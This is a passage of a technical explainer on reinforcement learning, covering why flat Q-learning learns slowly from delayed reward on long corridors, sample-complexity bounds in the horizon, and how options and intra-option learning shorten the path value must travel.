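# Why flat reinforcement learning is slow on long tasks, and what temporal abstraction changes

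## How a flat agent learns from delayed reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Researchers have used the method to train game players and robot controllers, and more recently to fine-tune large language models. In many of these tasks the reward comes late. A chess program gets its result only when the game ends, and a robot sent to fetch a cup receives no reward until it grips the cup.

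Most reinforcement learning agents are flat, meaning they choose and evaluate one elementary action at a time. Learning can be very slow when hundreds of these actions lie between a decision and its reward. One proposed remedy is temporal abstraction, which lets the agent treat a whole course of action, such as walking to the kitchen, as a single choice. Hierarchical reinforcement learning does this with a higher level that picks courses of action or intermediate goals and a lower level that carries them out.

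### A corridor as a decision process

A corridor has ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right, and a door at the right end of cell 10. An agent starts in cell 1. At each time step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. When it steps through the door, it receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. Every other move earns 0.

The cell number is the state, the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action. The actions are left and right. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every step. An episode is one run from the start to the door.

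Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines this by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, explained below. In the corridor, every transition probability is 0 or 1 because each move has a certain result. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In cell 7, each action has the same result whether the agent walked there directly or wandered for an hour. If the door opened only for agents that had first touched the left wall, the cell number would no longer be enough to predict what happens next, and the designer would have to add "has touched the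 wall" to the state.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards. Most methods weight that sum so that later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell 1 gets its reward on the tenth move, so its return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. From cell 10, the return is 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. It also gives faster routes a higher return. Without it, a policy that wanders for a thousand steps before going through the door would get the same return as one that walks straight there.

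The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy can act without planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

### The Q-learning update

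Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those values from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, usually starting at zero. After every step it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the largest table entry for the new state across all available actions a′, or zero if the episode has ended. The sum r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The bracket is the gap between the target and the old entry, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. This kind of update is called a backup because it carries value back from a later state to an earlier one.

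Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In the first episode the agent wanders the corridor, and every update leaves the table at zero because the rewards and the entries for the neighbouring cells are all zero. When the agent then steps through the door, Q(10, right) rises to 0.5 and no other entry changes. Suppose it walks straight down the corridor in the second episode. The first eight moves still leave the table unchanged. The move from cell 9 to cell 10 yields no reward either, but the best entry for cell 10 is now 0.5, so Q(9, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The last move raises Q(10, right) to 0.75.

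Cell 9 has gained a value from the estimate for cell 10, although no reward ever followed directly from cell 9 and the estimate for cell 10 was still wrong at the time. Learning an estimate from another estimate is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo learning instead waits until the episode ends and uses the return that actually followed each step. After one straight walk to the door, a Monte Carlo learner can update all ten cells at once, and the target for cell 1 is already the correct 0.39.

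Bootstrapping is still useful, partly because the observed return from a step depends on everything the agent did afterwards. If the agent wandered for 60 moves before it found the door, the return from its first step was 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002, which is a poor estimate of cell 1's value for an agent that goes straight to the door. A Monte Carlo learner must also wait until an episode ends before it can learn from it, and some tasks never end.

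Bootstrapping can also combine experience from different episodes. Suppose a side room opens onto cell 5, and the door at the far end sometimes jams, which ends the episode without reward. The agent has walked from cell 5 to the end ten times and found the door open nine times. Only the failed walk began in the side room. Without discounting, the Monte Carlo estimate for the side room is 0, because the only return seen from there was 0. A learner that repeatedly applies one-step backups to the same ten episodes until its estimates settle arrives at 0.9, because the side room leads to cell 5 and cell 5 leads to reward nine times in ten. If the process is Markov, 0.9 is the better guess, since the chance of a jam cannot depend on where the walk began.

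One-step bootstrapping makes good use of scattered experience, but each backup moves value back only one decision. Other flat methods speed this up by summing several observed rewards before using an estimate, or by replaying stored steps.

### The horizon

"Horizon" can mean the length of an episode, as it does in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). It can also mean how far ahead a discounted return effectively reaches, which depends only on γ. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Without discounting, it would collect the same return in 1/(1 − γ) steps, so researchers call this number the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

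That figure gives only a scale, and rewards beyond it still count. For γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. Chen and colleagues note that the figure is proportional to the number of steps after which a reward loses half its weight, which is 69 for the same γ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For a constant γ, this is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. The table gives these quantities for common settings, with ε at 5%, along with the value of the reward at the door to an agent that walks straight there from cell 1.

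| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps to half weight | Steps holding 95% of weight | Value at the start, 10 cells | Value at the start, 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 29 | 0.39 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 0.91 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

A designer who lengthens the corridor to 1,000 cells can hardly keep γ at 0.9, because the reward then all but vanishes from the values of the early cells. Raising γ brings it back into view, but there is a cost, and it shows up even where there is nothing to learn. Value iteration is a planning method for a computer that already has the full rules of the process. It sweeps through the whole table again and again, recomputing each entry as the reward plus γ times the expected best entry at the next state. Each sweep shrinks the largest error in the table at least by the factor γ. From this Chen and colleagues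 derive that the largest error falls below ε after at most

1/(1 − γ) × ln(initial error / ε)

sweeps. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its starting size takes up to about 46 sweeps with γ = 0.9, 461 with γ = 0.99 and 4,605 with γ = 0.999. The number of states does not enter into the bound; the effective horizon does. These are ceilings, and a particular task may need far fewer sweeps. A learner is in a harder position than this planner, since it must also find out the rules by acting.

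### Credit and sparse reward

When the agent finally goes through the door, it has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky raised this problem in 1961, and it is now called the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as the problem of learning to associate actions with outcomes in the distant future. They illustrate it with a small process that offers two actions in every state, where only the first choice affects whether the agent ends up with the reward. An example is a fork at the entrance that leads to two corridors, only one of which has a door. A method that gave most credit to the most recent moves would mainly reinforce steps that made no difference and give too little credit to the choice at the fork. Correct Q-values identify the choice that matters, because they differ between the two actions at the fork and are equal for both actions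 in every later state. But the agent has these correct values only once value has travelled all the way back to the fork.

According to the same survey, researchers agree informally on what credit means but not on a mathematical definition. In practice, most methods use action values as a stand-in, so for a Q-learner, assigning credit means learning accurate action values in its table.

The corridor also has sparse reward, since all moves but one earn zero. An agent that has never reached the door has no credit to assign, so it must first find the reward by exploring. Until then its table stays at zero, it has no reason to prefer right to left, and it moves at random. Starting from cell 1, a random walker takes 110 moves on average to get through the door, while an agent that knows the way takes ten. Once the agent has found the reward, credit assignment carries its value back to earlier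 cells. A change to the agent may improve only exploration or only credit assignment, so a faster learning curve alone doesn't show which improved.

Learning also depends on how the agent gathers its experience. An on-policy method estimates the value of the policy that is producing the behaviour, including its random actions. An off-policy method estimates the value of a different policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, whatever it actually does. In online learning, as Chen and colleagues define it, the agent collects its own data by acting and has to balance trying new things against using what it has learned. In offline learning, it gets a fixed set of past records and cannot interact further with the environment.

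### What "flat" means

The agent in the corridor is flat, meaning that it does not use temporally extended actions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way. The term goes back at least to *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which used "flat policy" for a conventional policy over primitive actions, those that last a single time step. The term distinguished such policies from the policies over options that the paper was introducing. An option is a course of action with its own policy and stopping rule.

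Even a large, sophisticated learner can be flat. A program that plays a video game from raw pixels with an enormous neural network is flat if it picks and evaluates one button press at a time. Flatness also doesn't limit what an agent can eventually achieve. Klissarov and colleagues point out that primitive actions alone can always represent an optimal policy, whereas an agent confined to a fixed set of options may be unable to behave optimally. The case for larger units therefore has to rest on how efficiently an agent learns or plans. Sutton and colleagues made it in those terms, arguing that conventional methods do not represent courses of action that persist for a variable time, and so cannot exploit the efficiencies that sometimes exist at a coarser scale.

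Longer actions could make learning in the corridor more efficient. The path length is the number of decisions between a state and the reward its value depends on. For a flat agent in cell 1, it is ten. If each action moved the agent five cells, the path length would fall to two, and value would have to propagate back from the door through only two decisions. The same change could also do harm. If the reward moved to cell 4, an agent that started in cell 1 and could move only five cells at a time would never land on it.

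Drawing on the wider literature, Klissarov and colleagues write that hierarchy may improve exploration, credit assignment and the transfer of skills between tasks, but they warn that a poorly matched hierarchy can slow learning. Finding a good one also takes computation and sometimes extra experience. How much does a longer path slow a flat learner, and does acting in larger units help?

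## Why the cost of learning grows with the length of the path

The usual explanation for slow learning on long tasks is that a flat learner must pass a reward back through every decision that led to it. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write that the first action benefits only once the reward has reached it through all the later ones, which can be very slow when the chain is long.

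### A corridor of 100 cells

Suppose the corridor has 100 cells, with a reward of 1 behind the door at the right end. All Q-values start at zero. The designer forces the agent to walk straight to the door in every episode, so that searching for it doesn't add to the count. The agent makes one update after each move. The step size α is 1, so each update replaces the old Q-value with the target.

As in the ten-cell corridor, the first episode changes only the entry for the last cell, and the second passes value back to cell 99. The entry for cell 98 stays at zero in the second episode because the agent updated it one move earlier, when the entry for cell 99 was still zero. Value moves back one cell per episode, so Q(1, right) first changes in episode 100. By the end of that episode the agent has taken 10,000 steps, with one update per step, and only 100 of those updates changed anything.

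Learning a corridor of d cells takes d episodes of d steps each, or d² steps in all. A longer corridor needs more episodes, and each episode takes longer. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the number of steps, and a corridor of 1,000 cells takes a million.

Designers seldom set α to 1, because in a task with random outcomes each entry would then reflect only the latest outcome. With α = 0.5, the reward still reaches cell 1 in episode 100, but the cell's entry is then only 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of its final value. The share of its final value that cell 1 has acquired after t episodes equals the probability of getting at least 100 heads in t tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The two are equal because each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old entry and takes a fraction α from the next cell, just as each toss leaves the count of heads unchanged with probability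 1 − α and raises it by one with probability α. Cell 1 therefore reaches half its final value when the expected number of heads is about 100. That takes 199 episodes with α = 0.5 and about 1,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps, with α = 0.1.

### How many sweeps a distant state needs

A straight walk down the corridor has the same effect as one sweep of value iteration, a planning method, because both compute each cell's new value from its neighbour's value in the previous round. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) uses value iteration to extend the argument from corridors to any map without random outcomes.

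Their Lemma 3.1 concerns a task with one goal state, a reward only for reaching it, and no discounting. The planner fixes the value of the goal at 1 and starts every other state at 0. On each sweep it updates all the other states at once:

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α maxₐ V(T(s, a))

Here T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from s. Let d be the number of actions on the shortest route from s to the goal. If α = 1, the value of s becomes correct after exactly d sweeps. If α is smaller, the number of sweeps until the value is within ε of 1 is on the order of

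(d + log(1/ε)) / α

"On the order of" means the true number lies between two fixed multiples of this expression. For d = 100, α = 0.1 and a tolerance of 1%, the expression is about 1,046, and the coin-tossing rule gives a little over 1,200. The tolerance adds little compared with the distance. Tightening it from 1% to 0.01% raises the logarithm only from 4.6 to 9.2, while d contributes 100 either way.

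The proof starts with a chain of states and treats the many small updates as a continuous flow. The shortfall in a state's value then equals the probability that a random count with mean αt is still below d after t sweeps, a continuous version of the coin tosses. Li and colleagues extend this to a general map using the fact that states nearer the goal always have at least as high a value as those further away, so the maximum in the update always selects a neighbour on a shortest route. Detours and dead ends do not affect the number of sweeps, but they add updates to each one. With S states and A actions, a sweep covers S × A pairs, so the total work is on the order of S × A × d. In a corridor, S equals d, so the work is again quadratic in d.

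The lemma also applies when γ = 1. The general upper bound on value iteration is infinite in that case, but the lemma's answer is finite because it depends on the distance to one particular reward.

Li and colleagues checked how well distance predicts planning time on two grid worlds, the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle) and a 2 × 2 Rubik's cube. They made 32 versions of each task, the original and 31 with different sets of macro-actions, which are fixed sequences of moves that the planner can choose as one action. The macro-actions changed the length of the shortest solutions. With α = 0.1, the researchers correlated the average solution length with the number of sweeps that value iteration needed. Two forms of the method and two stopping rules gave 16 correlations, from 0.901 to 0.998. (The main text mentions two exceptions to the 0.9 mark, but none appears among the detailed figures.)

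The lemma is already proved, so the experiment tested only whether an average distance is a good summary for a whole task, and it is. The correlations were higher when the planner stopped at accurate values than when it stopped at a successful policy, which makes sense because a policy can be right while the values are still rough. In the corridor with α = 0.5, for example, an entry of 10⁻³¹ is enough to make the agent prefer right to left. The experiment used planning with known rules, so it doesn't show how closely an agent that learns by acting would follow the same pattern.

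### What the quadratic count takes for granted

The order of the updates matters most. If the agent waits until the end of the first episode and then updates its steps from last to first, cell 99 gets its value from cell 100, cell 98 from cell 99, and so on down to cell 1. The whole table becomes correct after 100 steps and 100 updates, although each update still covers only one step. An agent that turns back near the door and then goes forward again can also carry value across several cells within one episode. The figure of 10,000 steps therefore applies only to a flat learner that updates in the order of experience and uses each step once.

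An unsuitable step size can make learning time grow far faster than quadratically. A natural choice is 1/t on the t-th update of an entry, which computes a running average. The coin in the comparison then lands heads with probability 1/t on toss t, so the expected number of heads grows only like the logarithm of t. To collect 100 heads, the agent needs on the order of 10⁴³ episodes. Learning is this slow because the early targets are all zeros and a running average gives them as much weight as later ones, so their influence fades very slowly.

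The count also depends on storing values in a table, where value can spread from the door to cell 50 only through every cell in between. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update for cell 100 also changes the estimates for states that look similar. This can carry value back sooner, but it can also give the wrong states value, and bootstrapping then bases further estimates on that error.

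Finally, the only reward is at the end. If the agent received 0.01 for each move to the right, Q(1, right) would become positive in the first episode and the agent would prefer the correct action from then on. Its estimate of the total reward would still take 100 episodes to complete, but the delay would no longer affect its behaviour. Long paths slow learning most when the consequences that distinguish two actions are far away, as at the fork between the two corridors.

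### Finding the reward is a separate cost

So far the designer has led the agent to the door. An agent that moves at random instead needs 10,100 steps on average to find the door of the 100-cell corridor, almost the same number as it takes to pass the value back.

That near-equality is specific to the corridor, where a wrong move sets the agent back only one cell. It disappears in a chain of 20 states where each state has two actions, one that leads to the next state and one that sends the agent back to the start. A random agent gets through with probability 2⁻²⁰ per attempt, so it needs about 1.05 million attempts on average, or 2.1 million steps. Passing value back along the same chain takes only 20 successful walks, or 400 steps.

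The table compares the two step counts. The last column gives the count for an agent that records where each action led and goes to the nearest untried action.

| Path length | Passing value back on straight walks | First reward: random moves in the corridor | First reward: random moves in the resetting chain | First reward: systematic search of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 2,046 | at most 65 |
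| 20 | 400 | 420 | 2,097,150 | at most 230 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | at most 5,150 |

The exponential growth comes from exploring at random. A flat agent can avoid it by searching systematically, without any larger units of action.

Slow exploration and slow propagation of value interact when nobody guides the agent. After a one-step Q-learner with α = 1 has reached the end of the 20-state chain once, only the last state has a positive entry. The agent still acts at random in the other 19 states and must get through all of them by luck before the second-to-last state can get a positive entry. The next round needs 18 lucky choices, and the one after that needs 17. The value takes about 1.05 million more attempts to reach the start. A method that passed the value back immediately would save half of all the attempts, whereas systematic search would save nearly all of them.

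Li and colleagues also divide learning into a first stage dominated by exploration and a second dominated by learning from what the agent has found. They base their measure of the first stage on the probability q that a random policy solves a state in one episode, which implies an average of 1/q episodes until the first success. For the second stage, they multiply the average distance to the goal by the number of actions. They then tested how well a weighted combination of the two measures predicted how much experience four learning algorithms needed on the same puzzles.

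On a logarithmic scale, the correlations for Q-learning's time to reach a set success rate were 0.95 and 0.79 on the two grid worlds, 0.86 on the Rubik's cube and only 0.40 on the 8-puzzle. For a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, they ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. These figures somewhat overstate how well the theory fits, because Li and colleagues chose the weights to maximise each correlation and left out runs that had not succeeded within 100 million steps. The fit still suggests that distance and discovery together account for much of the difficulty, but because the weights were fitted, it doesn't show how much each contributes.

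### More data, or only more updates?

Most of the experience in the 100-cell corridor was redundant. After one straight walk the agent had seen every transition it needed, and the other 99 walks only gave it more chances to update. If it had stored the first 100 steps and updated from them in random order, it would have needed 10,000 updates on average but no further experience. A computer can make that many table updates in a fraction of a second, while 9,900 extra steps on a real robot could take hours.

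One visit per transition is enough only if each action in a given state always has the same result. When outcomes are random, the agent has to repeat actions to estimate how likely each outcome is, and small errors in these single-step estimates can add up over a long horizon. Theorists therefore study how much data a learner needs in the worst case. To separate this question from exploration, they often assume a simulator that lets the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state.

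With discounting and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that no method can guarantee Q-values within ε of the truth with fewer samples than about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

This is the minimax bound, meaning the best guarantee that any method can give for the hardest task of a given size. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them achieve it, apart from logarithmic factors. Q-learning does not. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that it needs on the order of

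SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the effective horizon ten times as long. It multiplies the first bound by 1,000 and the second by 10,000.

To prove that Q-learning really does this badly, Li and colleagues constructed a task with only four states and two actions, so its difficulty comes from how far ahead the returns reach. They attribute the extra factor to over-estimation. Q-learning's target uses the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Bootstrapping passes this bias on to earlier states. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same one-step update achieves the minimax bound. Wainwright's 2019 version of Q-learning, which uses less noisy targets, achieves the bound with several actions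 too.

The step size matters here, as it did in the corridor. Li and colleagues list an earlier guarantee for the 1/t step size that contains the factor 2^(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. With a step size that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), the number of samples needed grows as the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ).

These bounds grow partly because the error tolerance ε is fixed while returns can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the tolerance becomes stricter relative to the returns as the horizon grows. Rescaling the rewards so that no return exceeds 1 removes two powers of 1/(1 − γ) from each bound, at least for the fine tolerances that the theorems cover. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to the effective horizon for the best methods and to its square for Q-learning. If we also count experience in stretches of 1/(1 − γ) steps, roughly one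 episode each, the number of stretches needed no longer grows with the horizon for the best methods, but still grows in proportion to it for Q-learning.

### Bounds that do not grow with the horizon

Jiang and Agarwal had asked in 2018 whether the same is true of agents that must also explore. In their setting, every episode lasts H steps and gives a total reward of at most 1. An algorithm succeeds when it finds a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow at least in proportion to H, as it did in every guarantee known at the time.

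Capping the total reward makes tasks of different lengths comparable. If an agent could earn up to 1 at every step, a tolerance of 0.1 would be a tenth of the maximum in a one-step task but a ten-thousandth in a task of 1,000 steps. The cap also allows the whole reward to arrive in a single step, as it does in the corridor. Many earlier analyses assumed that no single reward exceeds 1/H, which rules out such sparse rewards.

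Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved the conjecture with an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only with powers of log H. The algorithm uses a finite set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for any task with the given numbers of states and actions. To evaluate these policies without trying each one, it stores the outcomes it has seen for each state and action, then simulates episodes for other policies by drawing unused outcomes from this store. It collects more data from the environment only if the store runs out too often. It avoids step-by-step backups, which Wang and colleagues regard as the main obstacle in earlier work. However, the set of policies is exponentially large in the number of states and actions, so the computation is impractical.

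Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) made the running time practical in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*. Their algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation, estimates the transition probabilities and adds a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried, so that the agent explores them. Earlier algorithms of this type had to keep the error at each step to about ε/H to keep the total below ε, so the number of episodes they needed grew with H. Zhang and colleagues designed the bonus so that raising the estimate for the next step never lowers the estimate for the present one. Over-optimistic estimates therefore stay over-optimistic back to the first step, without an extra safety margin at each step.

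Later, *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) removed even the logarithm of H, but required a number of episodes exponential in the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) reduced this number to a polynomial, and *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the leading term to the best possible for contextual bandits, tasks in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives its reward at once. The last column of the table evaluates each formula for 100 states, two actions and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

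| Result | Episodes needed | Growth with H | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | logarithmic | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic | 220,000 |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | exponential in S | none | beyond any practical number |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | S⁹A³/ε² | none | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | none | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
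| Lower bound from contextual bandits | SA/ε² | none | 20,000 |

For a task of this size, the 2020 result with a logarithm is far more useful than the later ones without it. The 2026 guarantee approaches the lower bound only when ε is extremely small.

These theorems show that a longer horizon does not by itself force every flat learner to go through many more episodes. The algorithms in the table all choose primitive actions, yet they can cope with long episodes because a long episode also contains more data. An agent that spends 1,000 steps among ten states revisits the same states many times, and each visit is another sample of the same probabilities. This depends on the rules staying the same throughout the episode. If they can change from step to step, the agent has H sets of rules to learn, and the number of episodes must grow with H.

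The theorems' bounds are in episodes, though, and each episode still has H steps. In the simulator setting, Li, Wang and Yang count queries in batches of H because any algorithm needs at least on the order of H queries. Computation grows too, since Monotonic Value Propagation needs more backups to recompute its values when episodes are longer. Each time the number of visits to some state and action reaches a power of two, it recomputes them from step H back to step 1, covering every state and action at each step. A reward at the end can therefore influence the first decision after a single recomputation, without waiting one episode per cell.

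The bounds also treat the number of states as fixed, but a longer corridor has more states. With d cells, even the bandit lower bound of SA/ε² grows in proportion to d. If each episode takes at least d steps, a guarantee of that form allows a total on the order of d² steps, the same growth as in the corridor calculation. This is a worst-case figure, and an agent that knew the corridor had no random outcomes could need far fewer steps. Still, a theorem about long episodes in a fixed set of states gives no guarantee for tasks in which a longer path means more unfamiliar situations.

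The results also do not help the simple learner in the corridor example. Monotonic Value Propagation stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state, which is impossible when the states are camera images. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues left open whether a method that stores only values, as Q-learning does, could match the leading term of its bound. That same year, Wang and colleagues noted that the known bounds for very large state spaces still grew polynomially with the horizon, except where actions had fixed results.

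## How macro-actions and options shorten the path

In the 100-cell corridor, a flat Q-learner needs 100 episodes because each episode carries value back by only one decision. But a decision can last more than one step. If the agent decides only once every ten cells, the path shortens from 100 decisions to ten.

### Macro-actions and options

The simplest larger unit is a macro-action, a fixed sequence of actions such as ten moves to the right. Once the agent starts the sequence, it ignores the state until the sequence ends. This does no harm if the result of every move is predictable. But on a slippery floor where each move has a 10% chance of leaving the agent in place, ten moves carry it nine cells on average, and the full ten cells only 35% of the time.

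An option can react to such accidents, because it chooses each primitive action according to the current state. Sutton and colleagues wanted units whose course could depend on what the agent observes along the way, which ruled out fixed sequences. They defined an option by three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each primitive action in each state;
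- a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops on reaching each state.

In the slippery corridor, a designer could mark cells 11, 21, 31 and so on up to 91, and define the option "walk to the next mark". The agent may start it in any cell. Its policy is always to go right, and β is 1 at the marks and 0 elsewhere. The end of an episode also ends any option, so an option started in cell 91 lasts until the agent goes through the door. A walk from one mark to the next takes about 11 moves on average, but it always ends at the next mark.

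A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step, so the same learning method can handle primitive actions and longer options. The policy and termination condition of a Markov option, such as "walk to the next mark", depend only on the current state. A macro-action counts as an option only if the policy and termination condition may also depend on what has happened since the option started, such as how many steps have passed. Sutton and colleagues call options of this kind semi-Markov.

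### The option backup

An agent that chooses among options makes decisions at irregular intervals, so its problem fits a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can take varying amounts of time. For each state and action, the model gives the expected discounted reward during the action and the joint probabilities of the next state and the duration. Sutton and colleagues showed that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process. Standard planning and learning methods therefore keep their convergence guarantees when the agent chooses among options.

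Q-learning needs only a small change. Suppose the agent starts option o in state s, receives rewards r₁ to rₖ, and stops in state s′ after k steps. It then makes one backup:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ R + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The factor γᵏ accounts for the time the option took. If two options end in the same cell, one after 10 steps and the other after 50, the faster one gets the higher value.

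In the original corridor, without the slippery floor, an agent that starts in cell 1 and walks from mark to mark makes ten backups per episode. Let α = 1. In the first episode, only the last backup changes a value, and it gives the option in cell 91 the value γ⁹. The second episode gives the option in cell 81 the value γ¹⁹, and the tenth gives the option in cell 1 the value γ⁹⁹. A flat learner needs 100 episodes to reach the same value for cell 1. That takes it 10,000 steps and 10,000 backups, compared with 1,000 steps and 100 backups for the agent with options.

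In a corridor of d cells, options that last k steps reduce the experience needed from d² steps to d²/k. Options still help when the learning rate α is smaller. For example, with α = 0.5, cell 1 reaches half its final value after 19 episodes with options, compared with 199 without them. This calculation assumes that the designer has supplied an option that already leads the right way.

### Why long options shrink errors faster

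Value iteration can use options too. On each sweep, the planner sets the value of every state to the largest expected R + γᵏV(s′) that any available option offers, where k is the number of steps the option lasts. The reward R comes from the known rules, so the only error comes from V(s′), which the planner multiplies by γᵏ. Taking the maximum over options cannot increase the largest error. If every option lasts at least n steps, each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γⁿ.

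With primitive actions, each sweep of value iteration shrinks the error by a factor of γ. When γ = 0.99, halving the error takes about 69 sweeps with primitive actions and 7 with ten-step options. In *Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions*, Mann, Mannor and Precup (2015) extended this argument to state spaces too large for a table, where the planner fits a function to a sample of states. They point out that although the discount factor is part of the task, using longer options has the effect of lowering it.

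The guarantee covers only the distance to the best values that the available options can achieve, which may be lower than the best values overall. The factor by which this error shrinks depends on the shortest option, so adding a single one-step action brings it back to γ. When an option's duration k is random, its factor is the average of γᵏ, which is larger than γ raised to the average duration. With γ = 0.9, a fixed ten-step option shrinks the error to 35% of its previous size, but an option that lasts either 1 or 19 steps with equal probability shrinks it only to 52%.

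### Planning from room to room

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the effect in a grid world of four rooms connected by hallway cells. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three directions. There were eight options, two per room, each for walking to one of the room's two hallways. They gave the planner these options ready-made, along with exact predictions of where each would end and how long it would take. The only reward was 1 at the goal, and γ was 0.9.

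In the first experiment, the goal was in a hallway. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per sweep. With only the hallway options, all states in the rooms next to the goal had accurate values after one sweep, and all states in the grid did after two sweeps. Each sweep also took less computation, because the planner compared only two options in each state instead of four primitive actions.

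Then they moved the goal to the middle of a room, where no hallway option stops. The planner now needed both the primitive actions and the options. For two sweeps, value spread one cell at a time until it reached a hallway. From the third sweep it jumped from room to room, and by the fourth the estimates were close to correct everywhere. With primitive actions alone, value would have spread only three steps from the goal by then.

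Committing to an option until it ends can produce detours. Sutton and colleagues placed seven landmarks on a plane and gave the agent one option for walking straight to each. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, while the shortest possible route took 425. They proved that an agent never does worse, and often does better, if it drops an option whenever switching to another has a higher value. With this rule, the agent cut the corners of its route and needed 474 steps.

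An agent that can interrupt its options and reconsiders at every step may never follow one for longer than a step. It can then still benefit from having computed its values quickly with long backups, even though its behaviour no longer depends on committing to an option.

### Learning about many options at once

The option backup makes one update per completed option, however many steps the option took. A Markov option behaves the same way in a cell regardless of where it started, so the agent can learn more from the same run. On its way from cell 91 to the door, the agent passes through cells 92 to 100, and the rest of the walk from each of them is also a complete run of the option. The agent can therefore update all ten cells instead of only cell 91. After ten episodes, all 100 cells in the corridor have correct values.

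Experience with one option can also teach the agent about others. An agent walking from cell 41 to cell 51 does exactly what the option "walk to the end of the corridor" would do. Sutton and colleagues call learning from such fragments intra-option learning. In the simplest version, the agent takes a primitive action in state s, receives reward r and reaches s′. It then updates every option that would have chosen the same action in s:

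Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′)

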